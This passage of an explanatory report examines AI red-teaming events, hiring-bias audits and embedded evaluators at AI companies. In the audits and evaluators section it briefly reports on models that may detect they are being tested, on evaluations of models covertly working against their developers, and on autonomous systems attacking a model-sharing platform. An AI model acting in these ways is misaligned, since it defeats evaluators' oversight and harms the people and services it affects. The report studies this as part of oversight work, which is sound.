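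The individual examples are stronger evidence of what local testers can add. In a story about three Singaporean prisoners, a model chose names that linked each man's ethnic group with a stereotyped vice. A tester who didn't recognise the names could have missed the stereotypes. Another model accepted a false and insulting meaning of a Thai idiom. Answers in Hindi associated people from Bihar and Kashmir with crime.

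Some cases were still hard for local judges to decide. A participant flagged a model for suggesting cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner, but IMDA thought the advice might fit local custom. Some entries forced a model to choose between two groups, and the model may have picked whichever came first. Annotators also disliked having to label every answer either harmful or harmless.

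Another 308 people from seven countries took part online that December. Although they hadn't gone through the same two days of workshops, annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 entries, almost the same share as at the in-person event. This suggests that a larger and less selected group could also produce usable entries.

### A more specialised sequel

Singapore held a second challenge in January 2026, this time testing whether AI applications leak confidential data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes an invitation-only event with more than 80 experts from 14 countries. They included linguists, sociologists, AI researchers and cybersecurity specialists, and all had technical training beforehand. Terra Systems, a cybersecurity company, contributed the challenge design and analysis.

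Participants spent three hours on seven simulated applications, each in English and a regional language. They scored by retrieving a code hidden in the application, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was offensive. IMDA calculated success rates from all attempts, which makes them easier to interpret than the 2024 figures.

The applications were more vulnerable in regional languages than in English in three of the four categories of attack. In the category with the largest difference, 53% of attempts in regional languages succeeded, compared with 22% in English. In the fourth category, attempts succeeded more often in English (38%) than in regional languages (26%). An IMDA official warned in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that look robust in English can "quietly fail" when users switch languages.

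Hidden codes make scoring fairer, but they suit only clearly defined faults. A participant could not use this format to argue that a model insulted a caste or region. The applications were also simulations, so no operator had customers to inform or a live product to fix.

### What happened to the findings

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event shared their data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus (Crouse, 2023, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*). Humane Intelligence also released the dataset and used it in 2024 to create a bounty programme that invited people to work on algorithmic bias.

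The dataset did not identify which company's model had produced each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. Customers could not use the results to choose a safer chatbot, and journalists could not use them to ask a company about a specific fault in its model. Employees of Cohere and Google were among the authors, and the partner companies saw the report before publication, but the authors state that they did the analysis independently. In their summary, they suggest how developers could use the data for testing but list no repairs.

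The first Singapore report similarly identifies faults in the four models but describes no changes to them. IMDA recommends that developers use more representative data, tell users which languages a model handles well, and hire people with local knowledge for audits. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (2025) presents the report as a way to urge developers to act, but they remain free to ignore it.

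IMDA plans to turn the entries into a benchmark, which developers could run on every new model. The benchmark may be the exercise's most useful result, because a fault that one participant noticed could become a permanent test. But IMDA rewarded short exchanges, partly because they are easier to convert into test questions, so participants had little reason to look for harms that emerge over a long conversation.

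Participants in an autumn 2024 exercise involving Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a report on the weaknesses they had found. It never came out, according to a blog post by one of them, *unofficial publication* (2025). Several people told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST declined to comment. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing.

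UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, took a different approach by publishing instructions for others. Its playbook, released with Humane Intelligence, includes results on how generative AI can enable online violence against women (UNESCO, 2025). It grew out of an exercise at UNESCO and is for teachers, campaigners and policymakers, according to Global Teacher Prize's *New UNESCO Playbook Helps Communities Red Team AI for Social Good*. A school or women's group could use it to test a model without waiting for an invitation, but would still have to persuade the developer to respond.

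Only one of these events was designed to include a response from the developer. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 hackers tested one model, OLMo, developed by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel representing the developer decided whether each report justified a change to the model's documentation, and paid participants for successful reports. The panel had to adjust its criteria during the event. Participants got decisions on their reports, but only about what the developer told users about OLMo, not how the model behaved.

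| Event | Testers | What the public received | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 attendees and students | Report and dataset without company names | Reviewed the report before publication |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 hackers | Account of the event | Ruled on reports, updated documentation and paid bounties |
| NIST 2024 | Invited participants | No official report | None published |
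| Singapore 2024 | 54 experts and 308 people online | Report with examples and advice | Free to follow the advice or not |
| Singapore 2026 | More than 80 invited experts | Report with success rates | No live product to change |

### Oversight or display?

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and colleagues, applies the term to red-teaming after comparing six exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON in 2023. The exercises differed in what they tested, who took part and which decisions the results informed, and their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can help companies make AI safer internally, but they object to presenting it as a solution to every risk.

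Red-teaming can prove that a model has a fault, but failing to find one proves very little. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that it resembles a rapid Covid test, because only a positive result is very informative. A company that advertised how many thousands of people had tested its model would therefore be giving customers weak evidence of safety. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that current exercises focus on technical flaws in models, whereas red teams in other fields also examine the surrounding plans and organisations.

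Singh and colleagues share much of this criticism. They write that public events reveal an imbalance of power, because people may judge a finished system but not influence one still in development. They still defend the events because participants learn how AI fails and communities get a chance to define harm from their own experience. Singh and colleagues want the public to have a role earlier, and want evaluators to study how people experience AI in everyday life.

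Their evidence for the educational benefit comes from interviews and observation at three events, and they did not measure what participants learned. One contestant at DEF CON said many of her peers planned to work on generative AI when they returned to college. Another student worried that the companies were "just harvesting data" from communities that might not know what they were giving away. A participant in Tulsa, Oklahoma, thought most people in the room were beginners and the event had given them too much too quickly.

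The student's worry is reasonable because developers can use the entries to improve their products. Some companies pay crowdworkers for similar testing, while contestants at public events compete for prizes. But Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told even their paid consultants what they had done about the faults.

Some of this silence has a technical explanation. Developers can't usually repair a language model with a single patch, as they might ordinary software. They first have to establish whether a bad answer is part of a pattern, then decide whether to retrain the model, add a filter or change how a product uses it. A fix can also create a new fault. Google used a technique to make Gemini's pictures of people more diverse, and it contributed to images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Repairs may therefore take time, but a company could still tell participants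 that it had rejected their finding or was working on it.

Developers do get involved when the findings concern security. NIST reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents in a competition run by the company Gray Swan, and that several leading developers helped analyse the results. Caste bias in Hindi may not get the same attention, since it harms users without threatening the company's systems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook context and differences between users, which the Singapore participants contributed.

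"Theater" fits the 2023 DEF CON event best. It had White House backing and long queues, but no one could use its results to hold a particular company to account. The first Singapore challenge produced knowledge that an American test could easily miss, which supports Singh and colleagues' case for involving more people. The NIST exercise failed because the public never saw the findings.

The 2024 DEF CON event came closest to oversight because it tested a named model, OLMo, and the developer's panel had to rule on the reports. But CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants had to document flaws in a single model using a software testing framework, whereas the previous year's contestants only had to produce one-off bad answers in a chat window. This harder task favours people who already know how to design a test. The developer's side also decided what counted as a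 flaw, so a hacker who proved that OLMo behaved badly could win a bounty and a clearer warning to users without the behaviour changing.

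## Are professional auditors becoming the main audience?

Contestants at a public red-teaming event usually see only a model's answers. Professional auditors can sometimes inspect the model itself, its training data and the company's own test results, and in 2026 a few began working inside AI companies' offices. Auditors learn far more than the public does, but their agreements with the companies limit what they can pass on.

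### What privileged access reveals

How much auditors can find out depends on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chance to enter inputs and see outputs | Run test questions and try to provoke bad behaviour |
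| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Use that information to guide attacks |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights, activations and gradients | Make stronger attacks, study internal mechanisms, train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Trace faults to the data or to developers' decisions |

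A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer. Gradients show which small changes to an input would most shift the output in a chosen direction. An auditor with gradients can use them to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. An outside tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or would have answered without a separate filter. An auditor with white-box access can run the model without the filter. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further) and see whether it then gives the instructions. If it does, anyone who stole the model could get them too.

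Black-box tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test cases can change the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the fault. Outside-the-box information, such as training data, makes these problems easier to trace. Lighthouse, for example, needed Rotterdam's training data to discover how few young people were in it.

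*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. This access gives auditors concrete evidence about a particular system, whatever technique the developer used. The paper also argues that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is less certain with recent models, which may detect that they are being tested.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this problem as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. The others are that a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, and that safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for signs of covertly working against their developers, cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems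 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before there was a final version to test. Apollo hopes to do more work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports it.

Deep access requires confidentiality because an auditor who can see the whole model could copy or leak it. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including software that lets auditors run any test without copying the weights, secure research sites, and legal agreements like those in other audited industries. These measures can protect a company without weakening the audit much, but outsiders still can't repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).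 Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should at least disclose their access and methods. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a finding of no problems came from a week of chatting with the model or a month of studying its weights.

### New York's published hiring audits

New York City has tried to give audit results directly to the public. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit of software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary on its website and notify candidates, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains. Fines start at $500 for a first violation.

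The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens applicants for a warehouse job:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |

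The tool selects women three quarters as often as men, a ratio of 0.75. This calculation is much easier to follow than the mathematics behind COMPAS or a Shapley value, but the result is hard to interpret. The tool may have overlooked qualified women, or fewer of the women may have had a forklift licence. A tool that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1, so a good ratio doesn't show that the tool can identify good workers. It also doesn't help a particular woman find out why the tool rejected her.

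Many tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this method can miss bias because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the men in the top half score between 80 and 90 and the women between 55 and 65, an employer that interviews the 20 highest scorers will interview only men. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which Filippi and colleagues also consider unreliable.

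*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites research by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. One that publishes no audit may not use such a tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the rules. An applicant looking at its website can't tell which.

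In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The department had particular trouble with the employers that most need checking, those that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

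Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive enforcement and handled complaints inconsistently. Waiting for complaints works badly because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. They don't get past the first of the six steps, like the cleaner whose letter did not mention the fraud score. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

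Most of the known readers of the published audits are specialists. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed the audits in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, and used what they learned to build software that helps employers comply with the law. People who carry out these audits also wrote *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). They argue that numbers alone can't capture the effects of bias, so auditors should examine how a company governs its tool and assesses its risks before they calculate any ratios. This would make the audits more informative and create more work for auditors.

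An audit that nobody reads could still help applicants if employers dropped biased tools to avoid publishing bad results. American polluters cut their emissions for a similar reason. But an employer can more easily avoid embarrassment by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it, especially if the city is unlikely to check.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Unlike New York, makers of the most capable AI models give a few specialists much more information than the public gets and let them report on it. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the industry.

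Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work. Its six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says their access nearly matches that of the company's own risk-assessment team. METR publishes its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

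OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names. Each has a narrower task.

| Assessor | Question | What outsiders should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Two reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward)? | METR's own findings |
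| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception? | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Some findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information or to delay publication, though the details vary. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

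Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the agreement. Under the agreement's terms, Apollo could not publish a well-supported account from an anonymous employee, as a journalist could. But few journalists could spend four months examining a company's training data.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, faces a stricter limit. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. Transluce therefore cannot tell the public what it finds at the stage of development at which Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

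The main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well be valuable, since developers can fix faults that outsiders can only criticize, but it is a poor example of public accountability.

Other safety researchers have criticised the access given to assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This could discourage worried engineers from coming forward, and they are often the people auditors most need to hear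 from.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will know about at least some of the gaps.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's first major assessment inside Anthropic shows how much of what an embedded assessor learns can fail to reach the public. The assessment examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems can build better AI systems, AI could advance too fast for governments or safety researchers to keep up.

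Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, who held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

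The public could examine one major piece of the evidence in detail, an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

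METR also had evidence that could have helped readers choose between these figures. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it saw data on the stages of training, the computing power each used, the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts. Much of this was redacted, including an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

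METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of information they are missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain about them, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

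Readers don't always lose this much when companies have a right to redact. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. How much readers lose depends on the subject. Anthropic's rivals could learn a lot from an account of how it trains models quickly, but probably much less from an account of whether its agents misbehave.

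Inside access also let METR notice a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report, which no outside reader could have done. The public version, published in August, acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

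In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A member of the public could have criticised the same report, but would have been much less likely to get it changed.

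People outside the companies also read the published documents. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares the speed-up estimates that Anthropic gives in successive system cards, so he could place METR's figure of 1.9 alongside an earlier estimate of about 1.7. This shows that outsiders can use system cards to hold a company to its own numbers. However, readers have to follow the subject closely for months to know which number to look for, and a card gives only an outline. Casper and colleagues rank such summaries well below full documentation of a model's training and testing.

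### A new class of experts?

These cases support much of Pamuk's argument that technical transparency shifts power to experts. In New York, even audits written for the public have been most clearly useful to people in the auditing business. At the AI companies, specialists decide which questions to investigate, within limits the company sets, and interpret evidence that nobody else may see. Professional auditors are becoming the main outside audience for the most detailed information about AI.

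Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related danger in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors rarely have time to check all of an organisation's work, so they often check its systems for controlling that work instead. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to audit. In such audits, which Power calls "rituals of verification", a clean report reassures outsiders even if no one has looked closely at what they care about.

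New York's law nearly fits this description. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.98 while the applicants its tool rejects never learn that it exists. The Dutch government's plan to have IT auditors check public bodies against a set of standards runs a similar risk. METR's work at Anthropic fits the description less well, because its staff looked behind the company's published report and disputed parts of it.

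In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, that its ties to Anthropic are too close, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

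Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its criticism of the August risk report. That criticism shows that social ties haven't kept METR quiet, but it doesn't resolve the objection about authority. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. METR can only tell the public about a problem and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government will respond.

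Money may also influence auditors. Employers in New York commission their own audits, so an auditor known for harsh findings may lose business to a more lenient one. The embedded assessors have tried to avoid this. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

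An assessor that refuses fees can still depend on the company it assesses. Anthropic states that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but an embedded assessor needs the company's computers, data and permission to do its job. OpenAI approves the participating Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce hopes to return for a larger assessment in 2027 and might understandably worry about losing that opportunity. It can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, which is better than nothing, but they all belong to the organisation it is assessing.

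The same companies may also build and assess AI systems. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, the consultancy that helped Rotterdam build its welfare-fraud model. Accenture may still do a good job at Anthropic, but a firm that earns money from building AI systems for some clients and checking them for others has less reason to question whether an organisation should use one at all.

Common standards could reduce some of these problems. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and OpenAI told NPR in November 2026 that there were still no standards for embedded assessments. Evaluators have started to write their own. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe its working conditions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors test developers' specific safety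 claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

These commitments are voluntary, and a profession needs someone who can enforce its rules. A licensing body could certify competent auditors and remove those who hid a conflict of interest or signed a report they knew to be wrong. But licensing could also make the expert class more exclusive. Uber's drivers and IndieLabel's 17 lay auditors found real problems without professional qualifications. If regulators accepted evidence only from licensed auditors, such people would have to persuade a professional to take up their case. It would therefore make more sense to require a licence for privileged access than for submitting evidence to regulators.

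### The case for leaving it to specialists

Some information about AI is too dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could teach somebody else to do it. In such cases, the public may be safer if a few trustworthy people examine the evidence than if everyone or no one does. Anthropic gives this danger as one reason for relying on evaluators, along with the need to protect commercially sensitive information about computing power and training.

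People rely on experts in other fields without feeling powerless. Few patients read the trial data for a new medicine, and few savers inspect a bank's ledgers, but they benefit from the work of people who can. Someone who objects in principle to relying on expert auditors for AI would have to explain why AI is different, or else object to relying on experts in medicine too.

The comparison is a good defence of expertise, but AI auditing isn't yet held to the same standard. Doctors can lose their licences, and patients can sue them. Drug regulators can keep a medicine off the market. Listed companies must publish their accounts along with the auditor's opinion, so an investor who distrusts the auditor can still study the figures. When METR assessed Anthropic, the public received METR's opinion without most of the figures that mattered, and METR couldn't require any changes.

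A company can withhold material from the public and still share it with people other than the assessor. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report on 27 November 2026. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' progress. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

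Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that the committee could still see it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He could make this request because METR had been allowed to tell the public that important evidence existed and that Anthropic had removed it. Even from a heavily redacted report, an elected politician could learn enough to ask a precise question, though he did not yet have the power to get it answered.

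## Can AI assistants do an auditor's work for ordinary people?

Hardly anyone can get a specialist auditor to look at their case, but many people can ask a chatbot. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), published by the British legal charity JUSTICE, reports on a survey the charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Of 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot.

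An assistant could take over three parts of an auditor's work: translating a technical disclosure into plain language, drafting a request or appeal, and testing a system directly. It needs only the document to translate a disclosure, but it can't test a system without access to that system.

### Does a chatbot improve understanding or only confidence?

The cleaner who read that the city's fraud score was a "gradient-boosted classifier" could ask an AI assistant what that means. It would tell her that the model adds up many small decision rules. But the assistant can't supply information missing from the register entry, such as how many honest claimants the software flags. A fluent answer may also convince her without helping her judge the decision.

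*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; "XAI" stands for explainable AI) tested this risk with 306 people who played loan officers. Each judged ten applications, first alone and then after seeing a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactuals, on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots. Two chatbots used buttons and scripted replies, and one of these also commented on the participant's reasons for their first decision. The third used GPT-4 and accepted any question.

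| Explanations | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Correct final decisions | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chatbot with comments | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

Explanations of every kind made people more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI disagreed, and the GPT-4 chatbot had the strongest effect. People who used the chatbot also understood less well which facts most influenced the model than the other groups given explanations did. They didn't report more trust in the AI than those groups, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well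 they understand something because it has been explained to them.

GPT-4 is much weaker than current assistants, and the researchers added that group after registering their plans for the experiment. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas the bus driver would have more reason to resist a smooth explanation of why the bank was right, especially if he knew he had never missed a payment.

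Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people studied charts of how a model predicted bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. Some participants could question a chatbot about the charts, while the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups learned to predict rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 against its 121. But those with the chatbot were no better than the rest at predicting rentals, understanding the model or finding its faults. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and the experiment was a pilot for a larger one.

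A chatbot's design also affects how much people learn from it. In the 30 sessions reported in *SimXAI* (2026), people gave substantially more correct answers about a model when a new conversational layer replaced the one in an older system, TalkToModel. Four out of five preferred the new version. These results don't show that a chatbot teaches more than a well-written page.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) presents a chatbot that tries to correct misreadings of explanations. If someone draws a conclusion that an explanation can't support, the chatbot points this out and offers information that does address the question. For example, if the bus driver tried to work out from an attribution how much debt to repay, the chatbot could give him a counterfactual instead. Participants found this more useful than only being told what the explanation didn't cover, though they did not find the explanations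 significantly easier to understand.

People's confidence is easier to raise. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to seven types of explanation chart raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. People with less experience of such charts gained more. Trust seemed to rise because people felt they understood, which is worrying if they had misunderstood.

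None of these experiments gave people a register entry, an audit report or a decision made about them. The evidence supports using an assistant to explain jargon, but gives little reason to rely on it to judge whether a decision was right.

### Do AI-drafted complaints succeed?

A claimant can send a good letter without fully understanding the system that rejected her. The best evidence that AI improves such letters comes from complaints about American financial companies. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2015 to 2024. Using a language model raised the chance of a favourable outcome by an estimated 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

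The researchers used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of AI from differences between users and non-users. They found that people who were likely to do badly anyway used AI more, so simply comparing the two groups would understate its benefit. In three experiments with 1,010 participants, a model made complaints more likely to succeed by improving their presentation without changing the facts. This helps people who struggle with formal English, but it also suggests that companies had been treating equally valid complaints differently.

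Many people were already using AI this way. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that models had written or substantially altered 17.7% of complaints to the bureau by August 2024. But even a well-written complaint needs someone to act on it, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* states that the bureau had "gutted its consumer complaint program" by October 2025. The same complaint might therefore achieve less now.

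Lawsuits are a harder test because a judge checks whether the claim has a legal basis. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of American federal civil cases brought or defended without a lawyer rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise among plaintiffs and checked their complaints for signs of AI. Complaints with such signs cited more legal sources but were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

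AI didn't necessarily make these cases worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to need a chatbot because no lawyer will represent them, and many of the suspected AI users seemed to be suing for the first time. The Georgetown response also disputes how much of the rise in cases AI can explain. It points out that self-representation grew after the 2008 financial crisis too, and that AI detectors often misidentify writing by people whose first language isn't English. According to the response, Shah and Levy's data show that people without lawyers lost slightly less often and settled slightly more often after ChatGPT's release than before.

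AI tools for health insurance appeals have much higher reported success rates. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that Claimable, which charges $50 a case, says about three in four of its users get their refusals reversed. But in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people, more than 80% of appeals succeed anyway, according to Healthcare Dive. Claimable's rate therefore doesn't show that its software writes better appeals than patients or doctors do. The two groups of patients differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

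The greater benefit may be that more people appeal at all. Stanford HAI attributes the low number of appeals partly to refusal letters that patients can't understand, a problem an assistant can help with. Counterforce Health, a non-profit, drafts appeals for free and sends copies to state insurance regulators to alert them to patterns, so each appeal also serves as evidence about the insurer.

### How public bodies respond to AI-drafted letters

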